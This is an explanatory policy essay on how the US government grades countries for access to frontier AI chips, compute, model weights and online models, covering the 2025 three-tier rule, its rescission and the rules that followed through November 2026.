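# Grading countries for access to frontier AI, and what coarse tiers cost

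## What it means to grade a country for access to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, together with the computing power needed to build them. A small number of firms in the United States and China produce it, and the US government decides, largely country by country, who else may have it and in what form. On 19 November 2026, the US government began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to five more countries. One was Singapore, a trading hub that a government spokesperson said has "a strong rule of law" (quoted in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The official reason, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), was the risk of diversion, in which controlled goods or access reach a user whom the rules exclude.

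Grading a country means judging how risky it would be to supply it with frontier AI, and setting its terms of access based on that judgement. The unit being graded is strictly a jurisdiction, a territory with its own laws and enforcement, though "country" is the usual shorthand. US lists therefore have separate entries for Taiwan and Macau.

### Four channels of access

A country can get frontier AI through chips, rented computing power, model weights, or use of a model over the internet. The most important difference for grading is what a government can still do after it has allowed the wrong party access.

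Inspectors can check how many chips a company has. Megaspeed, a cloud company with headquarters in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which AI runs) from the American chipmaker Nvidia, according to press reports collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia's inspectors catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Soeriaatmadja (2026) reported in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* that police who searched the subsidiary at the FBI's request found empty server racks and no GPUs. An inspection can expose such a gap, but it doesn't bring the hardware back. US guidance even lets firms that bought controlled equipment without a licence keep operating it until further notice, as FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted. The supplier still controls the next shipment,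 which matters because companies have to keep buying new generations of chips to stay competitive, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out.

When a customer rents computing power, the chips stay in a data centre, often in a third country, and the customer logs in from elsewhere. The operator can end the rental, but that doesn't undo what the customer has already done with it, and a customer who has finished training a model keeps the model. The November rule gives data centres that already rent significant capacity to China-based firms 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this kind of control as a move from blocking single shipments to managing use over time, which requires more continuous work from enforcers.

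Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. Once a thief has them, the US export control agency warned in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), copies can go anywhere in the world instantly. No later downgrade reaches those copies. (The question arises only for closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. For open-weight models, which anyone may download, the Bureau required no licence.)

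Online use is at the other extreme, because a government can correct a mistaken grade within days or weeks, in either direction. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and that international access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails. A guess about a country might therefore be tolerable for online use even if it would be reckless for weights.

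### What the risk is a risk of

People who speak of a country's AI risk may have any of five things in mind.

- Diversion to a third country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared two sets of customs figures for 2024 and 2025: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't identify who moved them.
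- Misuse by the country's own government. This was the concern behind the first US chip controls of October 2022, which the Bureau justified by pointing to military planning, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.
- Misuse by residents. The Bureau's worry is that capable models help people without expertise, inside or outside a government, to make chemical or biological weapons or to attack computer networks.
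- Theft of weights. This depends on how well a data centre guards its machines and vets its staff, and on how hard a rival state tries. In May 2025 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judged AI projects to be far short of security that would hold against a state. The Bureau held that some risk of theft or diversion remains even with a vetted buyer in an allied country that has robust export controls.
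- Weak safety rules at home, so that a developer could build a dangerous model with nobody supervising. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples of large chip importers that lacked an effective regime for frontier AI in 2025.

A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. On 1 December 2026, less than two weeks after the licence requirement took effect, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, Jacob Helberg, described Singapore as the benchmark for trusted AI data centres (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*). The same government had just put Singapore on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk of chips leaking to China. Some of the praise is probably diplomacy. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*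 (2026) records Helberg's praise for Singapore's cooperation on export rules, and Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reported the prime minister's offer to help the United States check how companies use the chips. But both judgements can be true. A well-run data centre protects what is inside it, but an official can learn little from that about a trading company that re-exports servers. Conversely, a closed police state with strict customs might leak hardly any chips and use them all against its own citizens.

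A single overall grade has to combine these risks, and the combination may not suit the channel in question. A record of chip smuggling is a good reason to require licenses for chip sales, but a much weaker reason to stop a country's hospitals from using a model online.

### From evidence to an access rule

Grading a country in full takes five steps. The first two are collecting evidence, such as the mismatch in the Malaysian trade figures, and using it to score the country's risk on a continuous scale. A cut-off on that scale then decides the country's tier. Every country in a tier gets the same access rule: free sale, a quantity limit, a licence for each sale, or refusal. The last step is revision, when new evidence changes the score or officials move the cut-off.

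*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers for AI systems as categories based on expected harm, with the responses to each fixed in advance. The definition also applies fairly well to countries. Fixing the responses in advance is the useful part, because a country that knows the cut-off and the rule can work out what it would gain by improving.

In practice, governments skip steps. In its January 2025 framework, the Bureau picked eighteen favoured partners by two written criteria, but published no score: the government had taken measures against diversion, and local firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. The second criterion measures friendship at least as much as danger. After the June 2026 order, the British defence institute RUSI asked in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* who sets such tiers, by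 what published criteria, and what recourse there is for anyone on the wrong side of the line. Those questions are hard to answer when nobody outside government can see a score or a cut-off.

A country is wrongly trusted when its grade gives it more access than its true risk warrants (a false negative), and wrongly restricted when its grade gives it less (a false positive). Malaysia may have been wrongly trusted. If the customs gap does reflect smuggling, billions of dollars' worth of chips passed through the country before the United States added its licence requirement. The 2025 framework may have wrongly restricted some countries. It set one default cap, equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years, for every country in its middle tier, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia", as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) put it. Unless Switzerland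 and Saudi Arabia pose the same risk, the cap was wrong for at least one of them.

With the same evidence, a stricter cut-off means fewer countries are wrongly trusted but more are wrongly restricted. Only better evidence reduces both errors. Wrongful restrictions are easier to notice because restricted countries complain, as allies in the middle tier did in 2025. A wrongly trusted country has no reason to complain, so the error may stay hidden until a journalist or prosecutor finds it.

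### Credit ratings, the older system

Much of the evidence on what tiers do comes from finance, which has graded countries for about a century. Three private agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business. Each publishes opinions on how likely a borrower, including a national government, is to repay its debts in full and on time. S&P and Fitch share a scale that runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, for default. Plus and minus signs subdivide most of these grades. Moody's uses a similar scale with different labels (Aaa, Aa1, Aa2 and so on).

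The most important line on the credit rating scale is between BBB− and BB+. Borrowers above it are investment grade, and those below it are speculative grade, or "junk".

Investors use ratings partly to save labour, since a pension fund that holds bonds from sixty governments can't keep an analyst on each. They also use them because of rules. Many funds may buy only investment-grade bonds, and the best-known bond indices select borrowers by rating. Bank regulators use ratings to set capital requirements. Under the standardised approach of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, a foreign government's debt counts as zero when a bank calculates how much capital it must hold if the debt is rated AA− or better. Debt in the A range counts at 20 per cent of its value, and debt in the BBB range at 50 per cent. The rating agency therefore supplies something close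 to a score, and funds and regulators divide that score into tiers and attach consequences to each.

Two differences limit the comparison between credit ratings and grades for AI access. First, defaults are public, so a rating agency can check decades of its ratings against what borrowers did. Most diversion is hidden. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate rests on a median guess that about a quarter of it comes to light, and an export official who grades a country "safe" may never learn that the grade was wrong. Second, a rating agency doesn't write the bank rules that use its ratings, whereas in export control a single government gathers the evidence, grades the country and sets the terms, and it has its own trade and alliances to protect.

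### Why governments group countries at all

The most obvious reason to grade countries is a shortage of officials. The Bureau's workload grew sharply after 2010 while its funding stayed mostly flat, and by 2024 it could not pay for enough checks on buyers abroad. Congress has since raised its 2026 budget by 23 per cent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. That helps, but the Bureau's small staff still can't examine every sale in the world closely, and they can use a list of countries to decide where to look.

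Buyers also want to know what access they will have before they commit money to a data centre. The 2025 framework fixed country allocations for 2025 to 2027 "to provide predictability", but it provided little because the new administration abandoned it within four months. The June 2026 order was even less predictable for buyers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it came with no published criteria and, at first, no exceptions for allies.

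Listing a country also sends a signal to its government. The day after the Bureau released the November rule, Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centre companies more closely. That promise was made under pressure, and it's hard to say how much the listing contributed to it. Malaysia had announced customs checks on re-exported chips three days before the rule came out, amid the Megaspeed scandal.

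The alternative is to judge each sale on its merits. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chip sales to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Each application needs a certification about supply, an account of the buyer's security procedures and independent testing of the chips. Officials must also find out who the buyer is. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes how Chinese technology firms operate in Southeast Asia through several layers of holding companies, which makes the ultimate owner difficult to establish. The application documents describe the buyer only on the day of the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that export controls assume someone can verify how a chip is used afterwards but provide no way to do so.

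In practice, governments combine the two methods. Under the 2025 framework, licensing officers were to weigh the sensitivity of the destination, the quantity of computing power, and the security measures the buyer had agreed to, so the country's grade was one input to each decision. In the five countries of November 2026, the tier requires most buyers to obtain individual licenses.

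## The three-tier rule of January 2025

On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier US chip controls had restricted exports to named countries, whereas under the new rule exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions that removed most of the burden for some countries. The exceptions split the world into three groups, which commentators numbered as tiers. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. The next administration dropped it two days before that date, so it never took full effect, and most claims by its supporters and critics about its effects were forecasts.

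### How the Bureau sorted countries

The top tier held eighteen destinations besides the United States itself. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Norway, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The others were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Bureau's two criteria were measures against diversion and an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI for shared security interests. In the part of the rule on model weights, the Bureau justified the same list with a different second criterion, that firms would use AI for activities with significant economic benefits. Switzerland could plausibly meet the economic criterion and fail the security one, yet it was in the middle tier for both chips and weights.

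The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries already under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau kept its existing strict rules for them. Every other country went into the middle tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland shared that tier with Yemen.

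The Bureau published no score or cut-off, so outsiders had to guess why a country had missed the top tier. Harithas noticed that Poland and the Baltic states were absent despite their strong support for US security policy, and inferred that Washington also unofficially required partners to match its own re-export controls and enforcement. Hmaidi, an analyst interviewed by Euronews (2025), found the choice of European countries "baffling" and suggested that the excluded ones might be less advanced in AI. These explanations imply different remedies, since a government can hire inspectors to strengthen weak customs enforcement but can't do much quickly to expand a small AI industry.

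The rule also set out no procedure for moving into the top tier. A middle-tier government could get its chip allocation raised by up to 100 per cent by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips, and the Bureau would then add the country to a separate list. That list was empty when the rule was published.

### What each tier received

The Bureau's terms varied by access channel, so a country's tier greatly affected its access to model weights but did not affect its use of models online.

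| | Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chip orders | No licence | No licence, up to a yearly limit per buyer | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Large chip orders | No licence, after a certificate from the buyer | Licence, with a presumption of approval until the country reaches its allocation; separate limits for vetted companies | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
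| Closed weights above the threshold | No licence | Licence, with a presumption of denial, except for companies based in the top tier | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Online use of models | No new restriction | No new restriction | No new restriction |

The top tier's terms applied to companies both located and headquartered in top-tier countries. A buyer signed a certificate once, promising not to pass the chips to anyone outside the tier or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold.

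The quantity limits for everyone else used total processing performance (TPP), the US rules' measure of a chip's computing power, so that one limit could cover chips of different speeds. Any buyer outside the bottom tier could receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Harithas converts this to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time. These orders didn't count against the country's allocation. The Polish think tank PISM (2025) asked whether the United States could stop people from setting up fictitious companies to place small orders. The Bureau had partly anticipated this, counting all purchases under one ultimate parent together and excluding sales through distributors. But it relied on buyers to certify that they were still under the limit, and companies with no visible common owner would each have had a separate limit. Thirty such companies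 could have bought as many chips in one year as the rule allotted to a whole country for three years.

### The country allocation, worked through

Each middle-tier country had the same allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have to wait until 2028 for more. The allocation equals roughly 49,900 H100 chips, at a TPP of about 15,830 each.

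India has about 1.45 billion people, so its allocation came to about 34 H100s per million inhabitants. Malta has about 550,000 people, so the same allocation allowed it roughly 90,000 per million, more than 2,500 times India's figure.

A uniform allocation is less absurd than this ratio suggests if the aim is to stop anyone from building a cluster big enough to train a frontier model, because 50,000 chips in one building are as capable in Malta as in India, whatever the population. The Bureau described the allocation as enough for any model short of the frontier. But it also covered chips for ordinary purposes. Fifty thousand chips spread across the banks, universities and government offices of a country the size of India would have used up the allocation without forming a frontier cluster.

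The limit would also have become tighter over time. Harithas calculates that 50,000 H100s correspond to about 13,200 of Nvidia's then-forthcoming GB300 chips. Because the limit is in TPP, a country's permitted computing power would stay the same as chips improved, but it would be a shrinking fraction of what a frontier developer uses. The Bureau allowed for growth in developers' computing use in its limits for vetted companies, which rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, but it kept the country allocation flat.

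### The routes for vetted companies

A company could avoid the country allocation by becoming a validated end user, a buyer that US officials had vetted in advance. The Bureau offered two versions of this status.

The national version was open to companies based anywhere outside the bottom tier, and each authorisation covered one country. The limit per company in each country started at 633 million TPP, about 40,000 H100s, and rose to 5,064 million, about 320,000 H100s, in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these limits to keep each company about twelve months behind the largest clusters the Bureau expected. By 2027, one vetted company could have had more than six times the computing power available under licence to all unvetted buyers in its host country combined, and a country could host several such companies. Their chips would not count against the host's allocation, according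 to the Bureau's page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

In return, the company had to pass yearly outside audits of its data centre security, vet its staff, report twice a year on every chip it held, and remove Chinese-made advanced chips and certain networking equipment from its supply chain. The guidelines also called for an arrangement between its government and the United States, and the company could lose its status if either government cancelled that arrangement.

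The universal version let companies based in the top tier or the United States build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier under a single authorisation. These companies had to keep at least 75 per cent of their computing power inside the top tier, with no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Because the limits were percentages, larger companies could put more computing power in each country. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's entire allocation.

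Both versions, like the rest of the framework, depended on a headquarters test, which treats a company according to where its ultimate parent is based. An Indian company's data centre in London did not qualify for the top tier's exception, while a French company could keep controlled model weights in India. A Chinese company faced a presumption of denial wherever it operated. The Bureau therefore graded companies by their home country as well as grading the countries themselves. A later section considers whether that is a good idea.

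### Weights and online use

The Bureau also controlled model weights for the first time. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The Bureau used this threshold as a proxy for capability, and chose it because models below it were already in use around the world. Officials intended to refuse almost every application from companies based outside the top tier, because they believed one leak would be enough to give a terrorist group permanent use of everything the model could do.

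A closed model above the 10²⁶ threshold was exempt if it was less capable than the best open-weight model, since nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free to download. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open ones improved. Harithas saw an awkward incentive in the exemption for open models, because a middle-tier developer that trained a model on American chips could escape US control of the weights by publishing them.

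The Bureau wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on using models online through applications or programming interfaces, which let other software call a model. Vetted data centres could also rent out computing power to run models, rather than train the largest ones. A bank in Mumbai could have kept using the best American models, even though their developers could not have sent it a copy.

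### The case for the rule

The rule's defenders said, first, that it would give buyers certainty. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, promised "greater clarity" for foreign partners and industry. A published three-year allocation is clearer than an official's discretion, but data centres take years to build and pay off, and the Bureau declined to give any figures beyond 2027.

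Sullivan's other, stronger argument was about circumvention. The Bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. If only exports to some countries need licences, a smuggler can set up in a country where they don't. A worldwide requirement removes that option, and a limit on each country reduces how much can leak through it. Harithas describes the logic as an admission that the United States could not police every point in the supply chain and so tried to reduce the surplus of chips in circulation. The later Megaspeed affair shows how large the leaks might be. If most of the processors were about as powerful as an H100, that one company's reported imports would exceed the full allocations of two middle-tier countries.

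*The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), an explainer from Australia's United States Studies Centre, also describes a concern about where the largest clusters would be built. Advocates of the rule feared that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had plenty of capital and energy, would draw frontier training away from the United States to places with weaker security.

The Bureau also expected the low country allocation to lead companies to join the vetting programme and so improve their security. The reward was large, since a vetted company got its own limit instead of competing for a share of the country's. Yet Harithas doubted that local operators would benefit. Many had built cheap Chinese equipment into their networks and would have to replace it. They had also borrowed heavily, expecting customers to arrive quickly. An operator with loans to repay while it waited for approval might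 well lease its building to an American cloud company that already had universal status. The chips would then be more secure, but the country would have gained little control over its computing power.

Some middle-tier countries still stood to gain from the rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them make small purchases without one.

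### The case against it

The loudest objection came from Europe. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the seventeen that were not, including Poland, Austria, Portugal, Greece and all three Baltic states. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, issued on the day of the announcement, called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) objected that the rule treated NATO allies unequally as well.

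The single-market complaint is partly practical. The EU deliberately removed customs checks between its member states, so goods normally cross from Germany into Poland without them. Under the rule, a German buyer would have promised not to send its chips to a company in Poland without US permission, but there would have been no customs officers at the border to check.

It is less clear how much the lower tier would have hurt these countries. PISM counted about 5,000 advanced processors in Poland, a tenth of its limit through 2027, and noted that an agreement with Washington could double the limit. The rule had therefore affected Poland's status more than its supply. Hmaidi countered this kind of reasoning with the example of Portugal, arguing that a country with no plans for large data centres today might want them in five years. Both points are fair, and they suggest that the rule did little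 immediate harm to most of the seventeen, with an unknown amount to follow later.

The rule immediately hurt countries that were already building data centres at scale. Harithas judged that Malaysia would be hit hardest, with a projected 3.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2027, followed by India, with about 3 gigawatts planned. The American cloud company Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken the company over the 7 per cent limit, and one of its executives published a series of blog posts against the rule.

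Harithas's deeper concern was resentment. Supporters of the rule could say that middle-tier countries were losing little, since few had any prospect of building frontier AI. He replied that forbidding a country to try is quite different from telling it that it was never going to win. He expected these governments to comply in public while they looked for ways to depend less on Washington, such as turning to China, adopting open models, or jointly developing a modest set of their own AI technologies. He acknowledged that middle-tier buyers had no real alternative yet, because China's best AI chips were one to two generations behind Nvidia's in early 2025 and it could not make enough of them to supply the world. But he argued that restrictions give these countries a reason to create an alternative, as US sanctions on Huawei did for Beijing in 2019.

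Nvidia made a similar argument on commercial grounds. Its vice president Ned Finkle, quoted by the United States Studies Centre, said the rule would "only weaken America's global competitiveness". Nvidia's potential loss of sales is a reason to discount the warning somewhat, but the company was also well placed to know what its customers might do.

Enforcement of US export controls relies heavily on companies to report on themselves, and the United States Studies Centre argued that this gets harder as a rule covers more companies in more places. The Bureau's average time to process a licence had already climbed to 38 days in 2023, while its staff had grown only slightly. The Bureau estimated that the whole framework would generate just 800 additional submissions. That may have been realistic, given the exceptions, but the number of submissions is a poor measure of the work needed to check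 small buyers' certificates or confirm that chips were still where their owners had installed them.

### Why the government dropped it

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, and Jeffery Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told enforcement staff not to apply it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justifies the decision on the grounds that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler later called the rule "divorced from commercial reality", and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complained that it had made diffusion "a bad word".

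In its announcement, the Bureau objected that the lower tier offended governments and cost companies money. It didn't claim that Poland, Switzerland or any other country was safer than the rule implied. Officials were also still worried about third countries. On the same day, the Bureau issued guidance to help companies protect their supply chains against diversion, and Kessler promised to share the technology with "trusted foreign countries", which requires some way of telling which countries those are.

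The Bureau promised a replacement but gave no date. The old text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. That lasted until the Bureau formally removed most of the text in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reported.

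## How countries have been sorted since the three-tier rule was dropped

After May 2025 the US government had no general ranking of countries to replace the three tiers, but it still had to decide who could have advanced chips. For the next eighteen months officials based those decisions on other factors, including what a government offered in return, which chip was on order and where the buyer's parent company was based. In November 2026 they went back to a list of countries.

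### Deals with single countries

The government first replaced the three-tier rule with negotiated deals. In the week it dropped the 2025 rule, President Trump visited the Gulf, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports at the time mentioned up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The White House said that in return the Emirates would pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates and would tighten their own rules against diversion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

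By Harithas's conversion, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s in computing power. Each company therefore got permission for more than two and a half times what the 2025 rule would have allotted its whole country over three years. The risk of diversion through the Gulf is very unlikely to have fallen that much in ten months. Both governments had a lot of money to invest in the United States, and the administration wanted it.

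Unlike a tier, a deal can be tailored to a particular country. Negotiators can ask for specific inspections at a specific site and hold back the next shipment if the buyer breaks the agreement. But a poorer country has less to offer, however well it guards its chips. Other governments also learn little from the deal. Officials in Nairobi could see that investment helps, but not how much protection against diversion would have been enough without it.

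### Sorting by the chip and by the size of the order

For China, the administration set different rules for different chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security offered case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and for equivalent or weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's newer chips stayed under a presumption of denial. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 but more memory, so Chinese buyers could now apply for chips about one generation behind the best.

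A buyer can make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them, so the Bureau added a volume limit. An exporter may send China and Macau no more than half as much of a given chip as it sells to American customers. This limit rises with domestic sales, whereas the 2025 allocations were fixed. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send half a million to China, the main target of the controls. That is about ten times what Switzerland would have been allowed over three years under the 2025 rule, though officials could still refuse any application.

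Revenue was also a factor, as Trump had said in December 2025 that the government would take 25 per cent of the H200 sales. The January rule coincided with a rise in US tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The chips must be tested in the United States before they go to China, so the government can collect the tariff on the way.

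In March 2026 officials considered sorting by the size of the installation. According to press reports, a draft rule would have given a light review to installations with fewer than about 1,000 chips. For installations with 200,000 or more, the host country would have had to offer security guarantees or invest in American data centres. The department withdrew the draft within days of the reports.

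Grading orders by size makes sense if the fear is that somebody will train a frontier model, since that takes a very large cluster. It works less well against smuggling, because a smuggler can split a big order among front companies, as PISM warned about the 2025 rule.

### Who counts as a Chinese company

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that the 2025 rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, out of its original place in the regulations. The government's retreat from that rule therefore put the requirement in doubt.

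The Bureau settled the matter only on 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that the 2023 requirement remained in full force, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). For more than a year, the rules had been unclear about the buyers that the US government most wanted to exclude. This confusion was avoidable, and arose because the government abandoned the grading system without formally repealing it.

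The guidance also left a large gap, because a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur needed a licence to buy an H100 but could rent one from a nearby data centre without a licence. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau concluded that export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. The Bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014, long before anyone was renting chips to train large models.

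Regulators can also decide whether a company is Chinese by who owns it, rather than by where its parent has its headquarters. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended the restrictions of the Entity List, the US government's blacklist of foreign organisations, to any company at least half owned by one or more organisations on it. If two blacklisted Chinese firms each own a quarter of a Singaporean company and neither is its parent, the ownership test covers that company but the headquarters test doesn't. Only the headquarters test covers a wholly owned subsidiary of a Chinese firm that isn't on the blacklist.

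The ownership rule was in force for about six weeks before the government suspended it. According to the Federal Register (2025), the suspension runs from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 and is part of a trade truce in which China suspended new limits on rare earth exports. The suspension had nothing to do with whether Chinese subsidiaries had become less likely to divert goods.

AI companies also sort countries. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of the countries and territories where people may use their products, and in 2025 neither list included China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. These lists have two tiers, supported and unsupported, and the companies publish no score for any country. They can also treat parts of a country differently, as Anthropic did when it listed Ukraine but left out Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk.

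In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it didn't support, even if they operated in a supported one. It reasoned that a government such as China's could legally compel these companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services. The US government had no comparable restriction on online use at the time. Partners in joint ventures often split ownership exactly in half, which meets the Bureau's threshold of "at least 50" per cent but not Anthropic's "more than 50 per cent".

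AI companies' lists of supported countries are easy to get around. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with its models. Checking internet addresses, phone numbers and payment cards will stop casual users, but a determined company can buy all three in a supported country.

### One tier for everyone abroad

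The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 treated all foreign countries alike, requiring a licence for any foreign person to access Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who isn't a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, and any company not organised under American law. The definition depends on legal status, so it would cover a German student in Boston but not an American living in Berlin.

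Anthropic's list of supported countries was of little use for complying with this rule. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, which is enough to apply the list, but it doesn't show citizenship. The shutdown was therefore worldwide, and it cut off Americans as well, though the rule was aimed at foreigners.

All countries outside the United States were now in a single tier for access to these two models. A British hospital faced the same licence requirement as a buyer in a country under a US arms embargo, although Britain had been in the top tier in 2025. A single tier avoids arguments over whether Poland and Germany belong in different tiers, but it wrongly restricts every safe country.

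The order also reversed the priorities of the 2025 rule, which had applied its strictest terms to model weights and did not restrict online use. The change has some justification, because if a user gets working attack code out of a model in one session, ending their access afterwards won't take the code back. But the same is true of an American user, and nationality is a crude way to predict who will ask for attack code.

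The order was also hard to reconcile with the Bureau's earlier reading of export law. Wiley Rein notes that the Bureau had repeatedly held that a company isn't exporting when it lets foreigners remotely use software hosted on an American server, so long as they can't download it and don't receive any code or controlled technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 in a browser doesn't receive the model's weights, so on that reading ordinary conversations with it would have needed no licence. However, the model's answers could in principle contain controlled technology, and an agency can revise its opinions.

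The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted a set of named partners, which meant grading organisations one by one. On 1 July international users regained access to Fable 5, with tighter guardrails that limit what any user in any country can get from the model. Neither step required officials to rank countries. Foreign users had lost access to Fable 5 for nineteen days. That was short compared with the three-year allocations for chips, but any business that had built a product on the model had no warning and no substitute ready.

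### The rule of November 2026

The Trump administration replaced the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removes the worldwide licence requirement that the three tiers depended on. According to Morrison Foerster, it also removes the control on model weights and several of the 2025 exceptions, but it keeps an exception for chip manufacturing and still applies US rules worldwide to chips made abroad with American technology.

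The rule replaces the tiers with the licence requirements that applied before 2025 to three groups of countries, which US regulations label D:1, D:4 and D:5. Officials drew up these groups for older purposes. D:1 covers countries of national security concern, such as China and Vietnam. D:4 covers countries of concern over missile technology, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

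Location alone does not trigger a licence requirement for most other countries. Poland, Switzerland and India, all in the middle tier in 2025, are now treated the same as Germany. The table compares the terms for a large order of advanced chips under the two rules, excluding the new control on data centres with Chinese customers.

| Buyer | January 2025 rule, if enforced | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
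| Polish company in Poland | Licence, with approval presumed until the country's allocation ran out | No licence |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | Licence, with approval presumed until the country's allocation ran out | Licence |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Licence, with approval presumed until the country's allocation ran out | Licence |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | One authorisation for many countries, with percentage limits | No licence, but the exporter must report |
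| Japanese cloud company in Malaysia | One authorisation for many countries, with percentage limits | Licence |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Thailand | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Licence |

European governments that had complained about second-class status no longer have it, but buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia lost the option of small, licence-free purchases that the 2025 rule would have given them.

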